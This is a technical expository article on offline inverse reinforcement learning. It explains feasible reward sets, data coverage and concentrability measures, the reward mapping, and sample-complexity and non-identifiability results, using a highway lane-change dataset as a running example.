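# Feasible reward sets and coverage conditions in offline inverse reinforcement learning

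## Rewards, demonstrations and what a fixed dataset covers

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which gives a number to every action in every situation, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL instead infers the reward function from behaviour, usually recordings of a person or machine that does a task well (the "expert"). Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and Andrew Ng and Russell published algorithms for it in 2000. A recovered reward can help explain the expert's choices, and it can carry over to a changed environment where copying the expert's actions might fail.

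Inverse reinforcement learning seldom identifies a single reward, because many rewards can make the same behaviour optimal. The now common response is to estimate the feasible reward set, which contains every reward under which the expert's behaviour is optimal, instead of choosing one reward. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, trace this approach to work that Metelli and others published in 2021.

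In offline inverse reinforcement learning, the learner has only a fixed dataset. It cannot try an action to see what happens or ask the expert what they would have done in another situation. This is usual in practice, and sometimes safety requires it, because a learner that experiments with a real helicopter may wreck it and one that experiments in traffic may hurt people. What the learner can conclude then depends heavily on coverage, meaning which situations and actions appear in the data and how often.

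### A driving log as a decision process

Ten people each drove repeatedly along a simulated three-lane highway. Each run lasted 400 time steps, and at each step the driver carried on, moved left or moved right. The original log recorded 25 numbers per step, such as the speeds and positions of the driver's car and the cars around it. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, reduced these to five features. Four are yes-or-no entries for whether the road is free to the left, to the right and ahead, and whether the car is already changing lane. The fifth puts the car's speed into one of five bands, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 80 possible situations.

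Each of the 80 situations is a *state*, and each of the three manoeuvres is an *action*. The number of steps in a run, here 400, is the *horizon* $H$. The *transition model* $p_h(s'\mid s,a)$ gives the probability that the next state is $s'$ if the driver takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. The states, actions, horizon, transition model and a distribution over starting states together form a *Markov decision process (MDP) without reward*. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state, action and step.

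The theory of Lazzati and colleagues assumes a deterministic expert, one who always takes the same action in the same state at the same step. A coarse table can make the driver appear to violate this assumption. Two moments that looked quite different to the driver can fall into the same one of the 80 states, and if the driver acted differently in each, the choice of action in that state appears partly random. Lazzati and colleagues report this effect in the driving data.

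A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule for acting: $\pi_h(a\mid s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. Anyone who follows a policy through the environment produces a *trajectory*, a sequence of states and actions such as one driving run. Over many runs, the policy reaches each state-action pair at each step with some definite probability,

$$d_h^{\pi}(s,a)=\Pr(s_h=s,\;a_h=a\mid\pi),$$

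and these probabilities make up its *visitation distribution*. The pairs with non-zero probability are the policy's *support*.

Now add a reward $r_h(s,a)$. The *return* of a policy is the total reward it collects on average, and the visitation distribution turns this into a weighted sum:

$$J(\pi;r)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{s,a} d_h^{\pi}(s,a)\,r_h(s,a).$$

A policy is *optimal* for $r$ if no other policy has a higher return. Two related quantities measure what is still to come partway through a run. The *value function* $V_h^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected reward from step $h$ onwards for someone who stands in state $s$ and follows $\pi$. The *Q-function* $Q_h^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same expectation for someone who first takes action $a$, whatever $\pi$ prescribes, and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The two satisfy

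$$Q_h^{\pi}(s,a)=r_h(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p_h(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}^{\pi}(s').$$

A reward on a state-action pair the expert never visits doesn't affect the expert's return, because that pair has zero weight in the weighted sum. The reward can still determine whether the expert is optimal, since another policy may visit that pair and earn a higher return. To compare the two policies, the learner needs the other policy's Q-values, which depend on the transition probabilities of that policy's action, as the last equation shows.

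### The expert's data and everyone else's

An offline learner may have two sets of trajectories, both without rewards. The *expert policy* $\pi^E$ generated the first, which shows the states the expert visits and the actions it takes. A *behaviour policy* $\pi^b$ generated the second, which the learner uses to estimate the transition model. The behaviour policy may be the expert policy itself, so that one dataset serves both purposes, or it may be more varied. For their highway experiment, Lazzati and colleagues pooled the runs of all ten drivers as behaviour data and then treated each driver in turn as the expert. The pooled data include manoeuvres that individual drivers avoided. For example, two drivers never moved left, so only the other eight drivers' runs show what follows a move to the left.

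Data can also come in a single annotated file. In *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024) study trajectories from a behaviour policy in which every visited state comes with either an action the expert would take there or a yes-or-no label for whether the recorded action is one of the expert's. A driving instructor who watches recordings of learners and marks each manoeuvre as right or wrong would produce the second sort of file. Unlike two separate datasets, the annotated file gives the expert's choices in the states the learners reached, including some the instructor would never have got into.

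### Two kinds of ignorance

Suppose a driver is stuck behind a slow lorry and always moves left. To keep the arithmetic short, look only one step ahead. Moving left costs the driver some amount $c$ in effort or risk and certainly clears the road. Carrying on costs nothing now. With probability $q$ the lorry turns off, and otherwise the driver is still stuck at the next step, which costs 1. The Q-value of moving left is $-c$ and the Q-value of carrying on is $-(1-q)$, so the driver's habit is optimal exactly when

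$$c\le 1-q.$$

If the learner knows that $q=0.2$, every $c$ up to 0.8 fits the driver's behaviour. The driver may strongly dislike lane changes, hardly mind them, or even enjoy them (a negative $c$). More recordings would not help, since they would only show more moves to the left. Lazzati and colleagues stress that this uncertainty about the reward itself remains even when the expert's policy is known exactly. Zhao and colleagues give an extreme example: the reward that is zero everywhere is feasible for every expert, because it makes all policies equally good. To narrow the range, the learner needs a different kind of information, such as the same driver's behaviour on another road, the behaviour of other experts, or direct human feedback about rewards.

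Suppose instead that nobody in the data ever carried on behind a lorry, so $q$ is unknown. A candidate reward with $c=0.5$ explains the driver's behaviour if $q$ is 0.2 but not if $q$ is 0.7. The reward is fully specified, but we can't tell whether it explains the behaviour without knowing $q$, which is a fact about traffic. More runs from the same people would not reveal $q$, but a single dataset from drivers who sometimes carry on would.

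The reward is ambiguous in every IRL problem, online or offline, but ignorance about untried actions depends on who produced the data. An online learner can remedy it by exploring. An offline learner faces *partial coverage* whenever the behaviour policy never reaches some state-action pairs, and Lazzati and colleagues prove that the feasible set then cannot in general be learned, even from unlimited data.

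### Measures of coverage

The most demanding condition, *full support*, requires the behaviour policy to reach every action in every state at every step with non-zero probability. The highway table has 80 states × 3 actions × 400 steps = 96,000 such combinations. Each driver contributed 50 runs, so at any step one driver's log can contain at most 50 of the 240 state-action pairs. Full support is impossible when some states cannot occur at some steps. If every run starts in the same state, for example, the other 79 cannot occur at step 1. If only returns from the usual starting states matter, the behaviour policy needs to cover only the combinations that some policy could reach.

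*Coverage of the expert's actions* is a much weaker condition. Wherever the expert goes, the behaviour policy must take the expert's action with non-zero probability:

$$\pi_h^b\big(\pi_h^E(s)\mid s\big)>0\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ that the expert reaches at step } h.$$

Both policies begin from the same starting distribution, and at each step the behaviour policy has some chance of doing what the expert does. It therefore has some chance of following the expert all the way, so its support contains the expert's. The condition always holds when the expert generated all the data. It doesn't require the data to cover any other actions, so a dataset can satisfy it and still give no information about what would have happened had the expert acted otherwise. Lazzati and colleagues adopt the condition mainly for convenience, and note that a learner could drop it by pooling the two datasets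 to make its estimates.

Both conditions only concern whether a probability is zero, and a probability of one in a million passes. Finite datasets call for something quantitative. The *minimum non-zero visitation probability* is the smallest value that $d_h^{\pi^b}(s,a)$ takes on the behaviour policy's support. Call it $d_{\min}$. The chance that a pair with this probability is absent from $n$ independent runs is $(1-d_{\min})^n$, and this falls below a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ once

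$$n\ge\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln\big(1/(1-d_{\min})\big)}.$$

If the rarest pair has probability 0.05, 59 runs give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At probability 0.001, it takes 2,995 runs. The probabilities at one step add up to 1, so a policy that covers all 240 pairs of the highway table at some step has $d_{\min}$ of at most 1/240. Even if the policy visited every pair equally often at that step, the learner would need 718 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one particular pair there, more than the 500 that the ten drivers recorded in total.

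Unlike $d_{\min}$, which depends on the behaviour policy alone, *single-policy concentrability* compares the behaviour policy with some policy of interest $\pi$. In its worst-case form it bounds the ratio of their visitation probabilities. Xie, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Finetuning*, write the condition for finite horizons as

$$\max_{h,s,a}\frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_h^{\pi^b}(s,a)}\le C^*,$$

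with the convention that 0/0 counts as 0. A pair that neither policy visits therefore drops out, and a pair that $\pi$ visits and the behaviour policy never does makes the ratio infinite. The coefficient $C^*$ cannot be smaller than 1, because both distributions add up to 1 at each step and one cannot lie below the other everywhere. It equals 1 when the two policies visit everything equally often, as they do when the expert is the policy of interest and also generated the data.

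The smallest possible example has one state, one step and two actions. The behaviour policy takes action 1 95% of the time and action 2 5% of the time. The coefficient is 1/0.95, or about 1.05, for a policy that always takes action 1, and 1/0.05 = 20 for one that always takes action 2. If the behaviour policy never takes action 2, the second coefficient is infinite. The table lists these figures alongside the other measures.

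| Measure | Action 2 in 5% of cases | Action 2 never |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | yes | no |
| Covers an expert who always takes action 1 | yes | yes |
| Covers an expert who always takes action 2 | yes | no |
| Minimum non-zero visitation probability | 0.05 | 1 |
| $C^*$ for "always action 1" | 1.05 | 1 |
| $C^*$ for "always action 2" | 20 | infinite |
| Largest coefficient over all policies | 20 | infinite |

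When the behaviour policy stops taking action 2, the minimum non-zero visitation probability rises from 0.05 to 1, even though the data now cover less. The minimum is taken only over the state-action pairs that the policy visits, so it does not measure how much the data leave out. A large value means that the learner will soon have seen every pair the policy visits, but there may be very few of them.

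All these quantities are properties of the behaviour policy, not of the sample it produced. If action 2 never appears in a record of 59 decisions, the coefficient appears infinite, but a behaviour policy that takes action 2 5% of the time produces such a record about one time in twenty. The learner cannot be sure from the record alone whether the behaviour policy never takes an action or takes it rarely.

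### Covering one policy or covering all of them

Single-policy concentrability comes from offline reinforcement learning, where the data include rewards and the goal is a good policy. Theory in that field had concentrated on two extremes: imitation methods for expert data, and methods that mostly needed data covering every state and action, including ones that no sensible policy would visit. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) proposed $C^*$ as a scale connecting these extremes. Its version uses discounted, infinite-horizon processes and averages visits over time, whereas Xie and colleagues treat each step separately. Data from the expert alone have $C^*=1$. If the data distribution gives every state-action pair a probability of at least $m$, then $C^*$ is at most $1/m$.

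The older and stronger assumption bounds the ratio for every policy at once. Some policy takes each possible action, so a finite bound requires the behaviour policy to cover every reachable state and every action available there. In the right-hand column of the table, the data are perfect for judging "always action 1", but the all-policy coefficient is still infinite. Longer horizons widen the gap between the two coefficients. Suppose the behaviour policy picks each of three actions with equal probability, and only one exact sequence of ten actions leads to a particular state. A policy that follows the sequence always reaches the state, while the behaviour policy reaches it with probability $1/3^{10}=1/59{,}049$. The all-policy coefficient is then at least 59,049, even if the policy of interest never visits that state and has a small coefficient.

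Xie and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal return from about $H^3SC^*/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, where $S$ is the number of states, for small $\varepsilon$ and up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that no offline method can do substantially better in general. The data requirement grows in proportion to $C^*$, so a learner whose best policy has coefficient 20 needs about 19 times as much data as one whose best policy has coefficient 1.05. A learner that can explore from scratch needs about $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, where $A$ is the number of actions, so once $C^*$ exceeds $A$, learning from a fixed dataset takes more trajectories than exploring.

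These figures hold for problems small enough to write as a table. In larger ones, the learner describes state-action pairs by numerical features. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of offline reinforcement learning, reports that if the data are only required to cover these features, the learner can need on the order of $(d/2)^H$ samples, where $d$ is the number of features. With 10 features and 20 steps, this is about 95 trillion samples, although covering the features is typically enough in supervised learning. This is why researchers are interested in concentrability, though *A Tutorial* adds that some large problems cannot be solved with any polynomial amount of data even when concentrability holds.

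Zhao and colleagues brought the single-policy condition into offline IRL and relaxed it. Their average form adds up the ratios and divides by the number of steps times the number of states:

$$\frac{1}{HS}\sum_{h}\sum_{s,a}\frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_h^{\pi^b}(s,a)}\le C^*.$$

A deterministic policy takes one action per state, so at most $HS$ terms of the sum are non-zero and the average cannot exceed the worst case, though it can be far below it. If, at every step, the ratio is 1 in 79 of the 80 highway states and 20 in the remaining, rare state, the worst-case coefficient is 20 and the average is about 1.24. If a policy visits even one pair outside the behaviour policy's support, the average is still infinite, because one term of the sum is infinite. For policies that randomise, the average can exceed the worst case. In the one-state example, comparing the 95/5 behaviour policy with itself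 gives a worst-case coefficient of 1 and an average of 2, because both actions contribute a ratio of 1 and the divisor is still 1.

IRL also requires a choice of which policy to put in the coefficient's numerator. In offline reinforcement learning, the natural choice is the optimal policy for the observed rewards, and covering it well is enough because the learner can avoid everything else. Zhao and colleagues let the user choose an evaluation policy, which can be the expert policy. Good coverage of the expert lets the learner estimate the expert's return under any candidate reward. The learner may still be unable to tell whether that return is the highest possible, because that depends on the alternatives the expert passed over, and the coefficient for the expert policy can be 1 even when the data contain none of them.

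## The set of rewards that make the expert optimal

Even a learner who knows every transition probability and the expert's full policy has many candidate rewards besides the zero reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that Russell noticed this ambiguity in 1998.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell first characterised the set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. They then used linear programming to pick the reward in that set that best separates the observed policy from its competitors. Most later work proposed new ways to pick. Maximum-margin methods look for a reward under which the expert beats the alternatives by a wide margin, which assumes that the alternatives were clearly worse. Maximum-entropy methods assume an expert who acts partly at random and takes better actions more often. Bayesian methods start from a prior distribution over rewards.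 Even a uniform prior over rewards between −1 and 1 is a substantive assumption, because it makes some expert policies more probable than others before anyone has observed the expert, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) show in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*.

*Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) describes an IRL algorithm as a function that takes an environment and an expert policy and returns one feasible reward. An error analysis for one such function may not hold for another, so the paper instead analyses how much the feasible set itself changes when the learner's estimates are slightly wrong. Ng and Russell had described the set implicitly, by inequalities that a reward must satisfy. Metelli and colleagues turned these inequalities into an explicit formula that generates the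 rewards in the set.

### From inequalities to a formula

Write $V_h(s)$ and $Q_h(s,a)$ for the value function and Q-function of the expert's own policy. The expert is optimal in every state if no single departure from its policy does better:

$$Q_h(s,a)=V_h(s)\ \text{ if the expert takes } a,\qquad Q_h(s,a)\le V_h(s)\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

To show that the expert is optimal, it is enough to consider single departures from its policy. If none of them raises the return, then undoing the departures in a plan with several of them, one at a time from the last to the first, never lowers the return.

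Let $A_h(s,a)=V_h(s)-Q_h(s,a)$ be the *disadvantage* of an action, the amount the expert would lose by taking it once and then returning to its usual policy. For an optimal expert it is never negative, and it is zero for the expert's own actions. Substituting the equation that links the Q-function to the reward, and solving for the reward, gives

$$r_h(s,a)=V_h(s)-\sum_{s'}p_h(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s')-A_h(s,a)\,\mathbf 1\{\text{the expert never takes } a \text{ in } s \text{ at step } h\},$$

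with $V_{H+1}=0$, since nothing follows the last step. The symbol $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

Every feasible reward therefore has this form. Conversely, the formula gives a feasible reward for any numbers $V$ and any non-negative numbers $A$. The proof works backwards from the last step, where the reward for the expert's action is exactly $V_H(s)$. One step earlier, the reward is $V_{H-1}(s)$ minus the expected value of the next state. The expert then receives that value in expectation at the next step, so the expected total is $V_{H-1}(s)$. The same argument applies at every earlier step, so $V$ is the expert's value function. Any other action has a Q-value of $V_h(s)-A_h(s,a)$, which is no higher than $V_h(s)$, so the expert is optimal. Zhao and colleagues call this formula, as a function of $V$ and $A$, the *reward mapping*, and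 aim to estimate it from data.

The terms in $V$ are an instance of *reward shaping*, which moves reward from one step to another without changing which policies are best. Over a whole run, the value added on entering a state cancels, on average, the value subtracted one step before. Only the value of the starting state is left, and every policy $\pi$ has the return

$$J(\pi;r)=\mathbb E[V_1(s_1)]-\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{s,a}d_h^{\pi}(s,a)\,A_h(s,a).$$

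The disadvantages lower the reward only for actions the expert does not take. If all of those actions have strictly positive disadvantages, the expert's policy is the only optimal one.

For a deterministic expert, the formula has one free value for each state and step, plus one free disadvantage for each action the expert does not take there. The highway table has 80 states, 3 actions and 400 steps, which gives 32,000 values and 64,000 disadvantages, as many free numbers as the reward's 96,000 entries. Complete knowledge of the driver's policy and of the traffic therefore restricts the 64,000 disadvantages to be non-negative but removes none of the reward's degrees of freedom.

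If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, $V_h(s)$ cannot exceed $H-h+1$ in absolute value, because only that many steps are left, and a disadvantage cannot exceed twice that. Zhao and colleagues and *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) both limit disadvantages to $H-h+1$, which is too small. With one step left, that limit is 1, but if the expert's action has reward 1 and an alternative has reward −1, the disadvantage is 2. The missing factor of 2 affects constants but not how the required sample sizes grow.

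### Four motives for one lane change

In a two-step version of the slow lorry example, the driver moves left at step 1, which is certain to clear the road. Carrying on would have cleared it only if the lorry turned off, which happens with probability 0.2. At step 2 the road is clear and the driver carries on. The driver's policy is to move left whenever a lorry is in front, so it also prescribes moving left behind a lorry at step 2, although this driver never gets into that situation.

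Each column of the table is a reward that the mapping produces from a different choice of $V$ and $A$.

| Step, situation and action | Indifferent | Keeps to a rule | Wants a clear road | Enjoys moving left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, behind lorry, move left (driver's choice) | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 1, behind lorry, carry on | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, clear road, carry on (driver's choice) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
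| 2, clear road, move left | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2, behind lorry, move left (never reached) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, behind lorry, carry on (never reached) | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The driver's policy is optimal under the rewards in every column. In the first column, $V$ and all disadvantages are zero. In the second, $V$ is still zero, but every departure from the policy has a disadvantage of 1. In the third, $V$ is 0.5 at the start, 1 on a clear road at step 2 and 0 behind a lorry at step 2. Moving left at step 1 then has a reward of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Carrying on, with a disadvantage of 0.3, has a reward of 0.5 − (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0) − 0.3 = 0. In the last column, $V$ is 1 at the start and zero at all later steps, and carrying on at step 1 has a disadvantage of 1.

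The expert's data can leave the reward undetermined even on the pairs the expert visits. In the first row of the table, the driver visits the pair on every run, yet its reward can be −0.5, 0 or 1. This contradicts the common summary of IRL that the data fix the reward on visited pairs and leave it open elsewhere. On visited pairs, the data determine the transition probabilities and the expert's choices, but $V$ and $A$ stay free. If rewards can be of any size, the learner can assign arbitrary rewards to all the pairs the expert visits, work backwards to find $V$, and then choose rewards for the other actions that give them non-negative disadvantages, which makes the full reward feasible.

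An expert's behaviour can rule out only combinations of reward values, not individual values. Suppose the reward for carrying on at step 1 in the "wants a clear road" column rises from 0 to 0.4. Someone who carries on then earns 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 on average, while the driver earns 0.5, so the reward function is no longer feasible. Keeping the 0.4 but increasing the reward on the clear road enough would make the driver optimal again.

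On a different road, where the lorry turns off with probability 0.9 instead of 0.2, a driver who wants a clear road earns 0.5 by moving left and 0.9 by carrying on, and so should carry on. A driver who enjoys moving left should still move left. Both rewards fit the recordings from the first road, but they make different manoeuvres optimal on the second. To obtain their 2021 guarantees for carrying a reward to a new environment, Metelli and colleagues ruled out such cases by assuming that every reward feasible in the first environment fits what the expert would do in the second. They consider the assumption unavoidable, because an expert's behaviour shows that the chosen action is optimal but not how bad the others were.

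Estimating the set therefore postpones the choice of a reward, which anyone acting on the result must eventually make. A maximum-margin rule would pick "keeps to a rule" from the four columns because it gives the widest gaps at the two steps the driver goes through, but nothing in the recordings favours that motive over the others. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that most existing methods pick an arbitrary feasible reward and treat it as the true one, without estimating how much loss a wrong choice would cause. They propose choosing whatever has the smallest worst-case loss over the whole set. When the task is to report a single reward, this rule can select one outside the feasible set.

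### Optimal everywhere or optimal from the start

The inequalities behind the reward mapping require the expert's action to be the best one in every state at every step, including states the expert never reaches. Metelli and colleagues used this definition in both papers, and so did Zhao and colleagues, who note that it is stronger than the usual meaning of optimality. Lazzati and colleagues replaced it in their offline work with a weaker one. A reward is feasible if the expert's return from the usual starting states is as high as any policy's:

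$$J(\pi^E;r)=\max_{\pi}J(\pi;r).$$

The two definitions can give different results even for ordinary rewards. In the "wants a clear road" column, moving left carries a penalty of 0.5 at step 1 but none behind a lorry at step 2. Suppose the 0.5 penalty applies there too. Step 2 is the last step, so carrying on is then better than changing lanes by 0.5. The driver's habit is therefore not optimal in every state, and the reward fails the first definition. It satisfies the second because the driver never ends up behind a lorry at step 2, and from the start, moving left still yields 0.5 while the best alternative yields 0.2. Every reward that satisfies the first definition also satisfies the second, and the two sets are the same when the expert reaches every state at every step.

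The second definition doesn't depend on what the expert would do in states it never reaches. Those states have zero weight in the expert's visitation distribution on the left of the equation, and the maximum on the right is over all policies, so it doesn't involve the expert. In terms of the mapping, the disadvantages need to be zero only on state-action pairs the expert visits. In an unreached state, every action may have a positive disadvantage, including the one the expert would have taken. The expert is still optimal because its total disadvantage is zero, and no policy can have a lower total.

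The second definition helps an offline learner a good deal because it requires only enough recordings of each driver. The first requires the learner to know each driver's choice in all 32,000 combinations of state and step in the highway table, many of which may never occur.

The learner still needs the transition probabilities in states the expert avoids, because another policy might earn more there. Lazzati and colleagues state this as a theorem requiring the expert's action to be the best one in each state it reaches, whatever policy takes over in the states it doesn't reach. Checking only one such policy can give the wrong answer. For example, if we change the modified reward to give 0.5 for carrying on behind a lorry at step 2, a driver who carries on twice earns 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, which is more than the expert's 0.5, so the reward is infeasible. A learner that assumed anyone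 stuck behind a lorry at step 2 moves left, for a reward of −0.5, would calculate the alternative's return as 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 and wrongly accept the reward. Where the data leave transitions unknown, Lazzati and colleagues therefore estimate two sets, one contained in the feasible set and one containing it.

The second definition also has a geometric form. Treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visitation probabilities, and each reward as a direction. The return of a policy is how far its point lies in that direction, so a reward is feasible if no policy's point lies farther along it than the expert's. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use this picture for discounted processes, in which later rewards count for less by a factor $\gamma$ per step. They write membership of the set as a linear program. A reward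 is feasible if there are numbers $v(s)$ such that

$$v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\ \ge\ r(s,a)\quad\text{for every pair}$$

and the average of $v$ over the starting states, suitably scaled, equals the expert's return. The slack in each inequality is the disadvantage of that action. Kim and colleagues also restrict attention to non-negative rewards that add up to 1, which rules out the zero reward. A constant reward, equal on every pair, still passes and is just as uninformative. A solver may well return it, depending on its objective and how it breaks ties.

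### The distance between two reward sets

To say how accurate an estimated set is, one needs a distance between sets. In their 2023 paper, Metelli and colleagues compare two individual rewards by their largest difference on any entry, $d(r,\hat r)=\max_{s,a,h}|r_h(s,a)-\hat r_h(s,a)|$. The *Hausdorff distance* extends this to a true set $\mathcal R$ and an estimate $\widehat{\mathcal R}$:

$$\mathcal H(\mathcal R,\widehat{\mathcal R})=\max\Big\{\sup_{r\in\mathcal R}\inf_{\hat r\in\widehat{\mathcal R}}d(r,\hat r),\ \sup_{\hat r\in\widehat{\mathcal R}}\inf_{r\in\mathcal R}d(r,\hat r)\Big\}.$$

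The first term finds the true reward that the estimate approximates worst. The second finds the estimated reward farthest from anything truly feasible.

In the one-step lorry problem, the driver's habit was optimal when the cost $c$ of moving left was at most $1-q$, where $q$ is the chance that the lorry turns off. If $c$ can range from −1 to 1 and $q$ is 0.2, the feasible costs run from −1 to 0.8. A learner who estimates $q$ at 0.3 gets the range from −1 to 0.7, which is at a Hausdorff distance of 0.1 from the true set. A learner who reports only $c=0$ includes no infeasible costs but misses $c=-1$, the case of a driver who enjoys lane changes, so the distance is 1. A learner who reports the entire range from −1 to 1 includes every feasible cost but is still off by 0.2, because the range extends to 1 and the largest feasible cost is 0.8.

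The definition needs an adjustment if rewards can be of any size, because multiplying a feasible reward by any positive constant leaves it feasible. Lazzati and colleagues therefore divide the difference between two rewards by the largest absolute entry in either.

Metelli and colleagues prove that small errors in the transition model move the feasible set only a little. For a known expert policy and rewards between −1 and 1, their bound is

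$$\mathcal H(\mathcal R,\widehat{\mathcal R})\le\frac{2\rho}{1+\rho},\qquad \rho=\max_{s,a,h}\,(H-h+1)\,\big\|p_h(\cdot\mid s,a)-\hat p_h(\cdot\mid s,a)\big\|_1,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the errors over all possible next states. The reward mapping makes the bound easy to derive. Take a true feasible reward, keep its $V$ and $A$, and recompute it with the estimated transitions. No entry changes by more than $\rho$. Dividing the result by $1+\rho$ brings it back between −1 and 1 and leaves it feasible. If the learner also has to estimate the expert's policy, only whether the expert ever takes an action matters, not how often.

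Extra assumptions about the reward can destroy this stability. Many IRL methods assume that the reward depends on the state alone. Metelli and colleagues construct a case where the expert's action leads to state $s^+$ with probability $1/2+\varepsilon/4$ and otherwise to $s^-$, while the other action leads to each with equal probability. The expert is optimal only if the reward in $s^+$ is at least as high as in $s^-$. A learner who estimates the probability as $1/2-\varepsilon/4$ concludes that the reward in $s^-$ must be at least as high as in $s^+$. The true set contains the reward that is 1 in $s^+$ and −1 in $s^-$, and the nearest reward in the estimated set is 0 in both, so the distance between the sets is at least 1 however small $\varepsilon$ is. Without the restriction, adding $\varepsilon/2$ to the reward for the expert's action would have offset the error. Similar failures occur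 if the reward must be the same at every step or must give the expert a minimum margin over the alternatives. Metelli and colleagues note that state-only rewards may still be learnable, but not reliably by estimating the transitions and computing the restricted set from them.

### The cost of learning the set with free choice of queries

How much data does an accurate estimate take? Metelli and colleagues answer this for a learner with far more freedom than an offline one. It may name any state, action and step, and it receives a sampled next state and the expert's action in return. It must output a set within Hausdorff distance $\varepsilon$ of the true one with probability at least $1-\delta$. Their lower bound states that for any such learner there is a problem on which the expected number of queries is at least of order

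$$\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\log\frac1\delta+S\right),$$

where $A$, without a subscript, is again the number of actions. It applies when $\varepsilon\le 1/64$ and $\delta\le 1/32$, to problems with at least 9 states, 2 actions and 12 steps. It holds even if the learner already knows the expert's policy, so the cost comes entirely from learning the transitions.

An error in a transition probability can affect the reward over up to $H$ remaining steps, so the learner needs to estimate each probability to within about $\varepsilon/H$. This takes on the order of $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples for each of the $HSA$ combinations of state, action and step, or $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ in total. If the transitions are the same at every step, the learner can pool samples across steps, which reduces the total to the order of $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$.

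The two terms in brackets come from two kinds of hard problem. In the first, every action leads to a good or a bad state with equal probability, except one hidden action that makes the good state slightly more likely. The learner must identify that action with confidence $1-\delta$, which gives the logarithm. In the second, each action slightly raises or lowers the probabilities of many next states in an unknown pattern. The learner must distinguish exponentially many such patterns, which gives the $S$. For the highway table with $\delta=0.01$, the terms are about 4.6 and 80, so the second dominates, and doubling the number of states nearly quadruples the bound.

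The extra factor $S$ comes from estimating the entire set. The distance allows for the worst possible $V$, so the learner has to know the full distribution over next states. In 2021, Metelli and colleagues had compared the sets only against one fixed reward from each, for which a number of queries proportional to $SA$ was enough.

Querying every action in every state at every step equally often, until the confidence intervals are narrow enough, attains the bound up to logarithmic factors. Choosing queries more cleverly can therefore reduce the number needed in the worst case by at most logarithmic factors.

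The bound also applies to learning from a fixed dataset. A learner that can choose its queries freely could generate the dataset itself by following the behaviour policy, so an offline learner with the same target needs at least as many transitions in the worst case. Each trajectory contains $H$ transitions, so the offline learner needs at least about $H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, multiplied by the same bracketed factor. The number can be far higher when the behaviour policy seldom reaches some state-action pairs.

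## What cannot be learned about actions nobody took

A learner who can query any action can accurately estimate the feasible set from a finite number of queries. An offline learner may be unable to tell whether a given reward is feasible, even with unlimited trajectories, if the behaviour policy never takes some action that could matter. *Reward Compatibility*, by Lazzati and colleagues, proves this with an example small enough to check by hand.

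### Two environments that produce the same data

In both environments, every run starts in state $s_0$ and lasts two steps. Each state offers two actions, $a_1$ and $a_2$. In $s_0$, action $a_1$ always leads to $s_1$. Action $a_2$ also leads to $s_1$ in the first environment, but to $s_2$ in the second. All the data come from an expert who takes $a_1$ in every state, so every trajectory in either environment is $s_0$, $a_1$, $s_1$, $a_1$.

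A reward of 1 for any action in $s_0$ or $s_2$ and 0 for any action in $s_1$ is feasible in the first environment but not in the second. The expert collects 1 in both. In the first, both actions lead to $s_1$, so no policy collects more than 1. In the second, a policy that takes $a_2$ collects 1 in $s_0$ and another 1 in $s_2$, so the expert is 1 short of the best possible return.

Any method that estimates the expert's shortfall from the data, even a randomized one, has the same distribution of estimates in both environments, because the data are the same. The true shortfall is 0 in one environment and 1 in the other, and no estimate can be less than 1/2 away from both. The probability of being that close to 0 and the probability of being that close to 1 therefore add up to at most 1, so at least one of them is at most 1/2. In the corresponding environment, the method is wrong by 1/2 or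 more at least half the time. Collecting more trajectories doesn't help, because they are all identical.

The theorem holds for any metric on the estimates. Lazzati and colleagues extend it to experts who fall short of the optimum by an amount within a known range.

The same example shows that the feasible set cannot be learned. In the first environment, both actions in $s_0$ lead to the same place, so every feasible reward must assign at least as much to $a_1$ there as to $a_2$. In the second environment, a reward can assign −1 to $a_1$ and 1 to $a_2$ and still be feasible if it assigns 1 in $s_1$ and −1 in $s_2$, because both actions then yield a total of 0. Making this reward feasible in the first environment requires changing at least one of its two values in $s_0$ by 1 or more. With rewards between −1 and 1, the two feasible sets are therefore at a Hausdorff distance of at least 1, and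 any single estimate is at least 1/2 away from one of them.

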